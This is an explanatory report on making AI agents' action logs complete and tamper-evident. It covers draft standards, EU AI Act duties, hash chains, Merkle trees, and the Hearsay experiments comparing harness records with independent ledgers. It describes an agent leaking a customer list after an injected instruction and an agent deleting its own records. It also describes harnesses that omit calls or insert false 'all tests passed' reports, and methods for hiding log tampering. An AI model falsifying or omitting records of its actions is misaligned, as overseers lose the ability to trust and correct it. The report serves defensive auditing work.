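Zhao points out that these items do not include the arguments that set an action's effect, such as an e-mail's recipient. An entry for call 35 with all seven items would show that the refund agent, acting for employee 4471, asked the mail server to send a message at 09:36 and had permission. The entries for the ten legitimate replies would look the same apart from the times and identifiers, so an operator could follow the AIMS draft exactly and still be unable to pick out the e-mail that leaked the customer list. Operators may record more than the minimum, and OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, asks them to log such arguments. Zhao suggests adding them to AIMS itself.

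### Joining records from several systems

The missing recipient might exist in another system's log. The employee's chat window, the harness, the authorization server and the mail server each handle a different part of the task. Kuehlewind and Birkholz, whose records of delegations and permission changes came up earlier, propose four types of record in all:

- An interaction record contains what passed between the user and the agent, including prompts, replies, approvals and refusals. The employee's request to find and refund the customers belongs here.
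- An action record describes a call to a tool or service at the point where it took effect. Call 35 would produce one.
- A delegation record covers a handover of authority, such as the refund agent's to a sub-agent.
- An authorization transition record covers a change in permissions, with the state before, the state after and the trigger.

All four types carry a correlation identifier, a shared value that lets a reviewer match entries across separate logs. Most also carry a reference to an earlier event. To investigate call 35, an auditor reads the identifier from the mail server's entry and collects every record with the same value from the other systems. The auditor then follows the references from the e-mail back to the employee's request.

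No central system does this matching, so each request has to carry the identifier, for instance in a web header or inside the access token, and every program that handles the request has to copy it into its own log. Trace Context, an existing web standard, can carry such an identifier, but Kuehlewind and Birkholz say it would need to be extended to carry identities, delegation and permissions as well.

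If one program drops the identifier, the auditor has to match entries by time, which is unreliable when an agent sends eleven e-mails in about a minute. Zhao constructs a worse case, in which an agent's log entry for an e-mail has no correlation identifier and lists no permission, and the authorization server has lost its log for that hour. The auditor finds no permission in the surviving records, but one may have been granted.

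The identifier is most useful when several companies are involved. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026, September revision of the draft) describes a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Each company may have a good log of its own part, but without a way to join the logs, the user doesn't know whom to ask for a refund.

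The sample action record in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) has the same weakness as AIMS. It shows that an agent created a calendar event for a user, but not when the event was or who was invited. Kühlewind and Birkholz call their field names placeholders, so this may well change. The draft's history shows that it is still an individual draft that no working group has adopted, and that the IETF declined a request for a session on the subject on 6 July.

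### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. Zhao observes that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. An operator could therefore meet the requirement without logging the recipient field.

Under a July 2026 amendment, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include sorting job applications and assessing people's creditworthiness. For AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, it applies from 2 August 2028. Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider, which supplies a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

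These duties apply only to high-risk agents, and whether an agent is high-risk depends on the use or the product, not on how capable the agent is. The refund agent almost certainly falls outside the duties, because Annex III does not list handling orders and refunds. So do most agents that write code or manage someone's calendar. If the mail-order firm used the same software to rank job applicants, it would probably have to meet the logging duties for that use.

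Other laws may still require records of what an agent does when the AI Act's logging rules don't cover it. Kuehlewind and Birkholz say that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on company accounts, and the EU's second payment services directive require financial transactions to be attributable, authorized and auditable. Either could matter for eleven refunds, depending on what kind of company issues them.

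Two technical standards are meant to supply more of the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 covers common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN's page for its own edition. The European standard prEN 18229-1 also deals with logging. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the ISO text had reached its final draft and the European one its enquiry stage, and tied both to Article 12. Zhao found that by late September the ISO standard was still at the final-draft stage and the European one was under approval. A firm can prepare by buying the earlier draft of the ISO standard from DIN's publisher, but it may have to change its log format when the final text appears.

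### What full records cost

A log detailed enough to show whether the agent followed the firm's rules also holds sensitive material. For the refund task, it could include customers' complaints, payment details and the text of every reply. If the harness saves the output of each tool, the entry for call 18 contains another copy of the customer table, which an intruder who gets into the log can read without access to the database. The log may also capture secrets in tool arguments, such as a password that the agent puts into a shell command.

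Suppose agents at the firm export the 6.2 MB customer table 100 times a day and the firm keeps everything for 180 days. The log would then hold 18,000 copies of the table, about 112 GB, which would be cheap to store but hard to defend to a data protection authority. European data protection law requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for a purpose, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that comprehensive audit records can conflict with this. They suggest measures including redaction, encryption and hashing, but have not established which of them leave enough detail for an audit.

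Redaction means removing or replacing sensitive values before the harness writes the entry. It works well for passwords, because a reviewer hardly ever needs the password itself. Personal data is harder to redact, because a filter that blanks out every e-mail address also removes the recipient from every entry, and the reviewer can't tell whether an e-mail broke the firm's rule about attachments. Replacing each address with a consistent code, such as "outside-07", preserves more information, because the reviewer can see that two messages went to the same outsider. The reviewer can identify that outsider only if someone keeps a table linking the codes to the addresses, and the firm has to protect that table too.

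The harness can also record facts about a file before discarding its contents, for example that it had 48,000 rows and included bank details. This may be enough to recognise the leak at call 35. But the reviewer has to trust the program that produced the description, and can't go back to the file to answer a question nobody anticipated.

Hashing replaces the contents with a fingerprint. Kuehlewind and Birkholz recommend that action records refer to a tool's output by its fingerprint, and that the output itself be stored elsewhere, or encrypted if it must be in the record. An investigator who still has the file from call 18 can compute its fingerprint and compare it with the attachment's. If they match, the whole customer table left the company. If the agent deleted the working file, the firm can't work out from the fingerprint which customers to warn. The comparison also fails if the agent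 removed even one row before sending the file, because the two fingerprints would look unrelated even though the leak was practically the same.

A plain fingerprint of a short value, such as an e-mail address, hides very little, because anyone with a list of the firm's customers can hash every address on it and look for the result in the log. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this, but then only someone with the key can check a match.

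With access limits, the system keeps the full contents but restricts who may read them. A supervisor might see the recipient and the size of an attachment, while the file sits in a separate store that only an auditor can open. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose encrypting some records so that only a particular auditor can read them. Access limits slow the review, sometimes when time matters. A supervisor who notices an odd attachment late in the evening may have to wait until morning to learn what was in it. If the auditor loses the decryption key, no one can recover the contents.

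Even when the contents of the records are encrypted, the identifiers that link them show outside services that a larger task exists, roughly how big it is and which parties took part earlier. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest that a firm replace this chain with an opaque identifier whenever a request leaves the firm, and record internally which chain the identifier stands for. An outside investigator would then need the firm's cooperation to follow the trail, which is a problem if the firm itself is under investigation.

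How long to keep the records depends on how long problems take to surface. If a customer reports misuse of her bank details eight months after call 35 and the firm deletes its logs after six months, investigators would have nothing to start from. A firm can delete the bulky and sensitive contents early and keep the entries themselves for longer. Eight months later, it could still find the recipient, the time and the size of the file, but it could no longer open the attachment to check whether it contained her details.

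## Protecting the log against later changes

A firm that keeps its log entries for eight months must make sure nobody changes them in that time. Suppose an intruder takes over the refund agent's harness an hour after call 35 and replaces the fraudster's address in that call's entry with a real customer's. Every field still has a value, so a supervisor who opens the log the next morning has less reason to suspect a leak. The log server's administrator could make the same edit, and so could the agent if it has a shell tool and the log is on its own machine. *Faster Yet Safer*, by Hoang, Wu and Yuan, cites a survey in which 87% of respondents described log tampering as a top way for attackers to avoid detection.

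An intruder can also delete entries, change their order, or "fork" the log by keeping two versions and showing each to a different person. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tests a logging system for agents against all four kinds of tampering.

### Storage that the agent cannot write to

The simplest defence is to keep the log on a different machine. The harness sends each entry there as soon as the call finishes, through an account that can add entries but not change or delete them. An agent that follows an injected instruction to delete its own records, as in Yuan and colleagues' audit table example, lacks permission to do so.

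Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, acknowledge that their cryptography is unnecessary if the logging machine has a constant, fast and reliable connection to a trusted one. Many agents call outside services all day and have such a connection, so a firm should probably try sending log entries straight to a trusted machine before it tries anything more elaborate.

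The log server's administrator can still alter the logs stored on it. Many operating systems can mark a file as append-only, which lets programs add to the end but not change what is already there. But an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's rights, can usually remove the mark. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting entries. Cryptography can only reveal the deletion afterwards, if someone checks. Preventing deletion takes hardware that cannot overwrite, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout.

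### Hash chains and checkpoints

In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on all the entries before it. For entry e_i, the harness computes

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which produces a 32-byte fingerprint, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain starts from an agreed value h_0, such as a row of zeros.

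Take the entries for calls 34, 35 and 36 as a chain of three. The values here are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Original value | Value computed after an edit to e_2 |
|---|---|---|
| e_1 (call 34) | 5c1e | 5c1e |
| e_2 (call 35) | a907 | 3f62 |
| e_3 (call 36) | 18d4 | c07b |

If the intruder changes only the recipient in e_2, a reviewer computes 3f62 from 5c1e and the edited entry but finds a907 in the log. If the intruder also replaces a907 with 3f62, the reviewer gets c07b for the third entry, where the log has 18d4. To hide the edit, the intruder has to replace every value from a907 to the end of the log.

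The formula contains no secret, so anyone who can write to the whole log can recompute the rest of it in moments. The values 5c1e, 3f62 and c07b form a valid chain.

The reviewer can detect this only with a checkpoint, which is a copy of an original value kept where the intruder could not reach it. Suppose the harness sent 18d4 to the firm's accountants at 09:37. The reviewer compares it with c07b, the value now in the log, and knows that someone has changed at least one of the first three entries. A checkpoint also exposes deletions at the end of the log, which a chain alone can't do. If someone deletes e_3, the two remaining entries still form a valid chain, but the accountants' value no longer appears in it. The checkpoint does not show what the original entry contained, so the firm also needs a second copy of the log.

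A checkpoint is small enough to send by almost any route. Schneier and Kelsey describe a version of their scheme in which someone starts a log by reading about 22 digits over the telephone. They also suggest that machines hold checkpoints for each other. The refund agent's harness could send its latest value to the stock-ordering agent's harness, which would write it into its own chain and send its own value back. An intruder would then have to rewrite both logs to hide a change.

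### Signatures and erased keys

If the harness signs each chain value with a private key, the log server's administrator can no longer rewrite the chain unnoticed, because the new values would need signatures that only the harness can make. But an intruder who controls the harness can sign a rewritten history from the first entry onwards.

Forward integrity protects earlier entries from such an intruder. The harness uses each key for one entry, derives the next key from it with a one-way function, and erases the old key. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme it works roughly like this:

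1. The harness creates a random secret key, A_0, and sends a copy securely to a trusted machine.
2. For entry j, the harness computes the chain value and then an authentication code, a short tag that only someone with the key A_j can produce for that value.
3. The harness computes the next key, A_(j+1) = H(A_j), and erases A_j.

Suppose an intruder gains access after call 40 and finds A_41 in the harness's memory. Forging the entry for call 35 would require A_35, which the intruder could get only by running the hash function backwards. The trusted machine still has A_0, so it can compute A_35 by applying the function 35 times and then check the entry's original code. The intruder can delete the entry, but the trusted machine will detect that it is missing when it next receives the log.

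*Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) gives definitions and proven constructions for this kind of protection and applies them to access logs on machines that intruders later break into. Its first version dates from 1998, and Schneier and Kelsey worked on the same problem at about that time. In an e-mail quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), Kelsey said that at least two other people had apparently had the idea independently.

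Kelsey cautioned that the logging machine has to be trustworthy when it writes the entry, and this applies to every method in this section. A valid chain can cover a false or incomplete record. From call 41 onwards, the intruder has a working key and can log anything. Schneier and Kelsey warn that a careful intruder might fake the signs of an attack hours after the real one, so an investigator should not assume that the break-in began with the first suspicious entry.

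The harness also has to erase old keys completely. Agents often run on virtual machines, and operators may save copies of a machine's memory as backups. A copy from just before call 35 would contain a key from which an intruder could derive A_35 and every later key. Because the trusted machine shares the secret, whoever runs it could also forge entries. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) addresses this by letting an auditor check the entries without being able to write them.

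An intruder may also reach an entry before the harness has protected it. Hoang and colleagues describe an attack by Paccagnella and others that exploits a delay in Linux logging. The kernel places each new log message in a queue, and a separate program secures it later. The attacker triggers a burst of events to lengthen the wait, gains administrator rights, and edits the evidence of the break-in while it is still queued. The attack defeated every existing Linux logging system they considered.

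Computing the authentication code before a message enters the queue prevents an attacker from changing the message undetected while it waits there. QuickLog2, designed by Hoang and colleagues, takes 205 nanoseconds to compute the code for a 256-byte message, so computation time is little reason to delay this step. A harness that holds its entries in memory until the end of a task leaves them open to such changes for much longer.

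### Merkle trees and transparency logs

Hash chains are unwieldy when an outsider wants to check one entry in a long log. Suppose the log has a million entries and a customer's lawyer has the latest checkpoint. To confirm that an entry belongs to the log, she needs data for every entry between it and the checkpoint. For a random entry, that averages half a million hashes, or 16 MB.

A Merkle tree makes the proof much smaller. The log server hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash remains, called the root. Any change to an entry changes the root. In a log of eight entries, the proof for entry 3 has three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8 together. The lawyer hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of these in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the root.

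Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings are enough for 1,048,576 entries, so a log of a million entries needs

20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes.

The lawyer also sees only hashes of the other customers' entries, not their contents.

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach built a log of this kind for 80 million events. A complete proof for one event took about 3 KB, whereas they estimate that a hash chain might need 800 MB. Their prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 when another machine did the signing.

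They assume, as forward integrity does not, that the log server may be dishonest from the beginning, so it has to prove two things to outside auditors. A membership proof, like the lawyer's, shows that an entry is in the log. An incremental proof shows that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older one. Without incremental proofs, the server could go back to an earlier state, leave out call 35, continue from there, and still produce valid membership proofs for all the remaining entries.

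Suppose an auditor has one root from when the log had three entries and another from when it had seven. The server sends five hashes: one each for entries 1 and 2 together, entry 3, entry 4, entries 5 and 6 together, and entry 7. The auditor rebuilds the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all five. If both match the roots the auditor already has, the first three entries are the same in both versions.

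A dishonest server could still keep two logs and show each to a different auditor. The auditors therefore have to exchange the roots they receive, or the server has to publish each root where everyone can see it. If nobody asks for proofs, the server can change any entry without being detected.

Crosby and Wallach's design also lets the server carry labels up the tree. If the harness flags every e-mail that sends an attachment outside the company, a reviewer can request all the flagged entries with a proof that the server left none out. The same technique lets a firm delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others, which would help it limit how long it keeps customers' data. Both uses depend on the harness labelling the entries correctly.

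Transparency logs are append-only logs whose operators can use these proofs to show outsiders that a record is present and that the history has not changed. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Nordberg (2014) notes in *Auditable logs?* that it uses the trees Crosby and Wallach describe.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose that operators register agents' consequential actions in a transparency log, if possible before the records leave the environment where the agent runs. Once the log issues a receipt, the agent's operator cannot plausibly deny that the record existed in that form. Registering only a hash still reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time. To protect against a dishonest log operator, they suggest registering with several logs and checking that the logs agree. Their draft does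 not solve the case in which the operators of all the parts collude.

### A flight recorder for agents

Bindschaedler and colleagues combine several of these methods in a working prototype. Their recorder intercepts each tool call and writes an entry with mostly the same kinds of facts as the full entry for call 35. It then converts the entry to a fixed byte format, because two programs can write the same data with its fields in a different order, which would produce different hashes.

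The recorder chains the entries, groups every 100 into a Merkle tree, and chains the roots of the trees. At the end of each batch, it sends a 32-byte value to a public blockchain, a ledger kept by many independent computers so that no single party can easily rewrite it. It can also encrypt each entry under a separate key. The firm could then let an auditor read three entries without revealing the other 97, although a court that obtained the batch's key could read them all.

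To test detection, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 entries at ten positions for each kind of attack. They started from a plain log and added one layer at a time.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and blockchain checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
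| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. The Merkle trees caught 100% of those changes, but the simulated attacker altered entries without updating the stored tree values. A real intruder in control of the machine could also rebuild the trees. The result would resemble a forked log, which the recorder never detected without outside checkpoints.

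The test log also divided evenly into 100 full batches, but a log in daily use nearly always has an unfinished one. The refund task has only 40 calls, so with batches of 100, its entries might wait for a checkpoint until later tasks filled the batch. The intruder could rewrite call 35 in the meantime. A firm that uses such a recorder should close each batch after a set time, even if it isn't full.

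The full system added little overhead. It took a median of 47.6 microseconds per entry, compared with 20.3 for plain logging, and stored 512 bytes instead of 272. Logging all 40 calls of the refund task would take about two milliseconds. About one entry in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder was preparing a blockchain transaction, which a production system could do in the background. The general pattern held when Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed five real runs of a coding agent, but those runs contained only 38 events in total.

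They also planted failures in simulated logs and searched for them. A text search of the plain log for safety checks returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant. A search by field in the structured log returned only the relevant entry. The comparison is biased towards their design because they wrote the queries themselves and compared it with a plain log rather than a mature audit product.

### An auditor or a public blockchain

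Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much computation 100 checkpoints used on a test network and estimated prices from that. With one checkpoint per 100 entries, recording 100,000 entries would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, but $2.30 on a cheaper network that relies on Ethereum. On the cheaper network, a checkpoint every minute would cost about $3.30 a day. These figures are rough because fees and exchange rates vary, but price is unlikely to rule out the cheaper network.

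The firm's accountants could hold the same 32-byte values for almost nothing. The blockchain is more useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on who should hold them. Suppose the refund agent passes a claim to a courier firm's agent, and the two companies later disagree about who authorized a payment. The courier may not trust accountants the mail-order firm pays. It can verify a checkpoint on a public blockchain without trusting the mail-order firm or its accountants, and the checkpoint remains available even if the mail-order firm goes out of business.

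The two companies still need to arrange some things in advance. The courier has to know which blockchain account belongs to the firm's recorder. It also needs the log entry, the Merkle proof and perhaps a decryption key, none of which the blockchain stores. If the firm says it has lost the entry, the checkpoint proves only that some log existed. The companies should therefore agree beforehand on who stores the records and when to disclose them. They could name an auditor in the same contract, which removes much of the blockchain's advantage for companies that already do business together.

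Bindschaedler and colleagues consider hash chains with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. They also accept that where two parties have agreed on an auditor, a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler than the approach they argue for. They compared these options in theory but did not test them against each other. With any of them, an operator can delay a checkpoint to gain time to change the log, so an outside party has to notice when a checkpoint fails to arrive.

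For the mail-order firm, a separate log server and a checkpoint sent to its accountants every minute would probably be enough. If the firm worries that the accountants might lose the checkpoints or help to cover something up, it can also send each checkpoint to a second outside party. A public blockchain makes more sense for an agent that deals with companies its operator has never met.

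## Finding actions the log leaves out

A separate log server, a hash chain and a checkpoint every minute protect only the entries that the harness writes. Suppose the harness never writes an entry for call 35, but chains and signs entries for the other 39 calls and sends its checkpoints on time. The accountants' values still match the log. The log has integrity, because nobody has changed its entries since the harness wrote them, but it lacks completeness, which requires an entry for every relevant action. Numbering the entries wouldn't expose the gap, because the harness would number them 1 to 39.

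Financial auditors check separately whether recorded events really happened and whether every event was recorded. As Zhao explains, an international auditing standard calls the first occurrence and the second completeness. To test completeness, auditors start from a source outside the company, such as a confirmation from a third party, and look for the matching entry in the books. Someone auditing an agent's log usually has no such outside source.

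### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that an auditor cannot establish completeness from the agent's log alone. For example, the claim "every e-mail the agent sent had a valid grant" can be true in one history and false in another that produces the same log. In the first, the agent sends e-mails a and b, both with valid grants, and logs both. In the second, it also sends e-mail c without a grant and does not log it.

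The proof makes three assumptions:

- The agent and the team that runs it write the log. They may leave out an action, but they never record one that didn't happen.
- Other parties, such as a separate team running the mail gateway, accurately record what passes through their systems. The agent's team cannot alter those records.
- The auditor uses a sound rule, which answers "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. In all other cases it answers "undecidable".

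The argument then takes four steps:

1. The auditor reads only the agent's log, which is identical in both histories, so the rule must give the same answer in both.
2. "Supported" would be wrong in the history that includes c.
3. "Contradicted" would be wrong in the history without c.
4. The rule must therefore answer "undecidable".

The same argument applies to any log that the agent's team writes. The log could be complete, or the team could have left out a forbidden action, and the auditor can't tell which from the log alone. Signatures and checkpoints don't help, because they cover only the logged actions, which are the same in both cases. In one of Zhao's examples, a signed log of three e-mails passes verification even though the mail gateway delivered four.

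The gateway's log does distinguish the two histories, because it has an entry for c. That entry proves that the e-mail was sent, but not that it lacked permission. To prove that, the auditor also needs the authorization server's complete log of grants for the period. If that log has no grant covering c, the claim is false no matter which other records are missing, because one proven violation refutes a claim about every e-mail. Supporting the claim requires evidence that would have revealed any violation.

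The conclusion follows almost directly from the definition of a sound rule. That definition allows no mistakes, whereas real auditors accept some risk of error. A firm that has tested its harness thoroughly has some reason to trust the log, but that reason comes from the tests, not the log. The argument also assumes, in the team's favor, that the team never invents entries. Without that assumption, there would be more histories that the auditor couldn't rule out.

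### How often harnesses leave things out

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, looked for this problem in real harnesses. They first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, mostly for coding, and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the harness. Three keep an append-only log, but the harness writes it, and in one case also computes its checksum. The other thirteen keep nothing comparable.

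An AI model made these judgements and had to cite a file and line for each. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the last. Human annotators checked only a sample of verdicts on other properties. They agreed with 26 of 33, just below the 80% that Dai and colleagues had required in advance. The result is plausible, but it would be stronger if people had checked it. The result also excludes products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

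Dai and colleagues then ran five of the harnesses on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks re-created failures from production systems, such as a "dry run" option that changes data anyway, and six came from a public collection of real software bugs. Each harness attempted each task twice, for up to seven minutes each time, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model. The researchers repeated all 140 runs with DeepSeek V4 and did another 84 runs with GPT-5.5 across three of the harnesses.

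In a separate test, they made a coding tool called aider write false records during 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a false sentence in which the model reported that every test had passed. Aider's hash chain verified on all 28 records because it covered whatever aider wrote.

Another harness, SWE-agent, omitted tool calls from its records without any interference. It accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent several at once, or added an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, the harness rejected the whole reply, requested another, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In the GPT-5.5 runs, 19 of its 28 records lacked at least one tool call, and 37 of the 412 calls were missing in total. Of these, 21 were missing because the model sent several calls at once and 14 because of a rejected argument. The other two are unexplained.

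SWE-agent blocked most of these calls, so the log mostly left out attempts rather than completed actions. A reviewer could still need to see those attempts. If the refund agent had tried to send out the customer list at call 20 and the harness had blocked it, that attempt would have been an early warning.

Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from one product, SWE-agent. The misleading records look orderly and complete, so a reader who has only the record can't tell which ones have gaps.

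### Why careful reading is not enough

Dai and colleagues tested whether an attentive reviewer would notice that something was wrong with an altered record. They took 115 records and made a copy of each, in which they removed a passage, rewrote one or added one describing something that never happened. They then gave the originals and altered copies to three AI models and to human annotators, without letting any reader compare the two versions. Three people judged each copy, and the majority view counted as the human verdict.

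| Reader | Altered copies it flagged | Clean originals it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Human majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85% is less impressive because it also flagged 42% of the clean records. All four readers detected removed passages less often than invented ones. DeepSeek, for example, caught 80% of the invented passages but only 22% of the removed ones.

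Over five rounds, Dai and colleagues revised the script that made their alterations until Claude Sonnet 5, shown the original and altered copies side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, which is not reliably better than chance. Careless alterations would probably be easier to detect. But a harness that drops an entry while it is running doesn't have to edit an existing record.

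The false aider records gave a similar result. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, neither Claude Sonnet 5 nor DeepSeek could tell a record with a missing reply from an honest one. Claude Sonnet 5 doubted 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones.

Both did much better with the invented sentence about passing tests, which no test output in the record supported. They doubted it in 14 and 11 of the 14 records, respectively. But when asked only what had happened in the run, which is what a supervisor reading yesterday's log usually wants to know, Claude quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times.

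The records still helped with diagnosis. The three models correctly identified the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the record, compared with at most 17% when they had only the final code. But the models overrated their evidence. They labelled 87% to 96% of the passages they cited as resting on something other than the agent's own words, while a mechanical check found that only 41% to 69% did. An AI reviewer may therefore diagnose a fault correctly but leave the firm far too confident in the record behind the diagnosis.

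### Comparing two records in both directions

Dai and colleagues address this with an independent record, which they call a ledger. A proxy program between the harness and the model copies every request and reply. A second program records each process that starts and each file that changes on the agent's machine. The ledger is append-only and hash-chained, and a public service timestamps its latest entry.

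Simply giving an AI model the ledger made little difference. On the first set of runs, it changed how often the models named the fault by two percentage points or less. Dai and colleagues did not test whether the ledger would help a model find alterations. Instead, they used an ordinary program that compares the two records item by item.

The mail-order firm could do the same with the harness's log and the mail gateway's log:

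1. Before reading either log, choose the period and the kind of action. Decide which fields must agree, such as the recipient and the fingerprints of the text and attachment. List any differences that the firm should expect.
2. Convert each log into a list with one item per e-mail.
3. For each e-mail in the gateway's list, look for one in the harness's list with the same values. If there is a match, cross both off so that neither can match again.
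4. Report each e-mail left in the gateway's list as missing from the harness's log.
5. Report each e-mail left in the harness's list as lacking any evidence that it was sent.
6. Set aside the differences listed in step 1, such as an e-mail that was still waiting for delivery when the period ended. An investigator examines the rest.

If the harness omits call 35 from the log, step 4 reports an unlogged e-mail to the fraudster. If the harness logs the call but substitutes a real customer's address, step 4 reports two problems: the e-mail to the fraudster is missing from the log, and the gateway never delivered the logged e-mail to the customer.

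A shared correlation identifier makes matching faster, but the firm shouldn't match on it alone, because the harness could attach the right identifier to an entry that lists the wrong recipient.

Dai and colleagues' version compares text exactly, so each record format needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines of code to split records into items. Some formats also need exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes. An exemption can depend only on an item's place in the record, because an attacker could copy exempt wording.

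### How well the comparison worked

The test on the 84 GPT-5.5 runs is the most convincing because Dai and colleagues fixed every rule and exemption before the runs took place. The program checked one record at a time and reported 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It reported missing calls in 15 of them, and SWE-agent had in fact failed to record those calls.

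It missed two alterations, one of which changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool output of a run. That output never went back to the model, so the proxy had no copy of it.

A program that rarely flags anything would also have few false alarms. To rule this out, Dai and colleagues compared 199 clean records with the ledger from a different task, and the program flagged all of them.

The program detected the alterations in 109 of 115 altered records from the DeepSeek runs, which covered all five formats. It found all 28 rewritten passages, 43 of 44 removed ones and 38 of 43 invented ones. But with the exemptions that Dai and colleagues had named beforehand, it also flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals. They reduced this to one by adding exemptions after reading some of the records, so the lower figure is not a fair test.

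The researchers later ran the remaining two harnesses with GPT-5.5 under the fixed rules. The program flagged none of the 56 clean records and reported 52 of 56 alterations. Those 52 include eight removals in one harness's database format, but the researchers' preregistered script found only three of the eight because it couldn't decode the exported text properly. A firm copying this method should expect similar trouble with its own log formats and test the method on each format before relying on it.

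Dai and colleagues found one weakness when they gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger entries, and asked it to add inventions that would escape notice. The program caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine passage, because it checked only whether the passage appeared somewhere in the ledger.

A stricter version lets each ledger entry match only once, as in step 3 above, but the attacker exploited its exception for repeated messages. After Dai and colleagues narrowed that exception, the program caught all 50 attempts in a second round but also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

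A harness can also give the model false information. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues made a harness change failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the log. The proxy then copied the false results. However, the program watching the machine had recorded each test's exit code, a number that indicates whether a process succeeded. The exit codes revealed the changes in all 11 runs where a test had failed, with no false alarms in 14 normal runs.

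None of this stops a dishonest operator from rewriting the ledger. The model's provider may also have copies of the calls. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, its copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger exactly, but in the later runs it returned only 192 of 268 calls for one harness and 234 of 316 for the other. An auditor who depends on the provider should find out beforehand which calls it stores.

Dai and colleagues published their failed predictions too, and 45 of their 59 predictions for the later experiments held as written. But their evidence comes from short coding tasks run by one research group. An agent that works for days across a dozen business systems would need several independent records, and matching them would be harder.

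### Where to put the independent record

The firm can record the refund agent's actions in four places outside the harness.

| Place | What it can record | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model gateway | Requests to the model and its replies, including the tool calls it asks for | Actions the harness takes on its own, separate actions inside a script, and use of a model by another route |
| Mail or network gateway | E-mails sent, or connections to other systems | Other channels, actions within one machine and often the contents of encrypted traffic |
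| Authorization server | Permissions requested, granted and refused | Each later use of a token, and actions with a static key or an existing login |
| Receiving service | The refund, message or database change that took effect | Actions at other services, and which agent acted if several share a credential |

A model gateway records an agent's requests for every tool, but it can't establish that a requested action took place. If the agent runs a script that sends eleven replies, the model gateway may record only the script and one request to run it, whereas a mail gateway would record eleven e-mails. The mail gateway would not record a customer list that the agent uploaded to a website instead of e-mailing.

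The authorization server's log gives less direct evidence of what the agent sent. One token with permission to send mail could cover all eleven replies, and the log would look the same if the agent sent a twelfth. An auditor can match log entries to individual e-mails only if the firm requires a separate grant for each e-mail.

The receiving service is usually the best source of evidence about an action's effect, because it carries out the action. For the eleven refunds, that service is the payment system. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes receipts that the receiving party attests. An outside service would have to agree to issue them, and the firm would have to collect them and match them against its log.

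Receipts from the harness are weaker because the harness can leave out a receipt or sign a false one. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a harness that signs a receipt for each tool call, containing fingerprints of the input and output. The model doesn't have the signing key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call it invented. This is useful against a model that claims to have checked an account when it didn't.

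A gateway can support a claim of completeness only if the agent cannot bypass it. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues closed every network route except the one through their proxy. They also gave the harness a database account that could not add entries under the other recorder's name. In their earlier runs, the harness and the other recorder shared an account, so a harness could have forged ledger entries, although none did. The mail-order firm would also need to block direct mail connections and webmail from the agent's machine.

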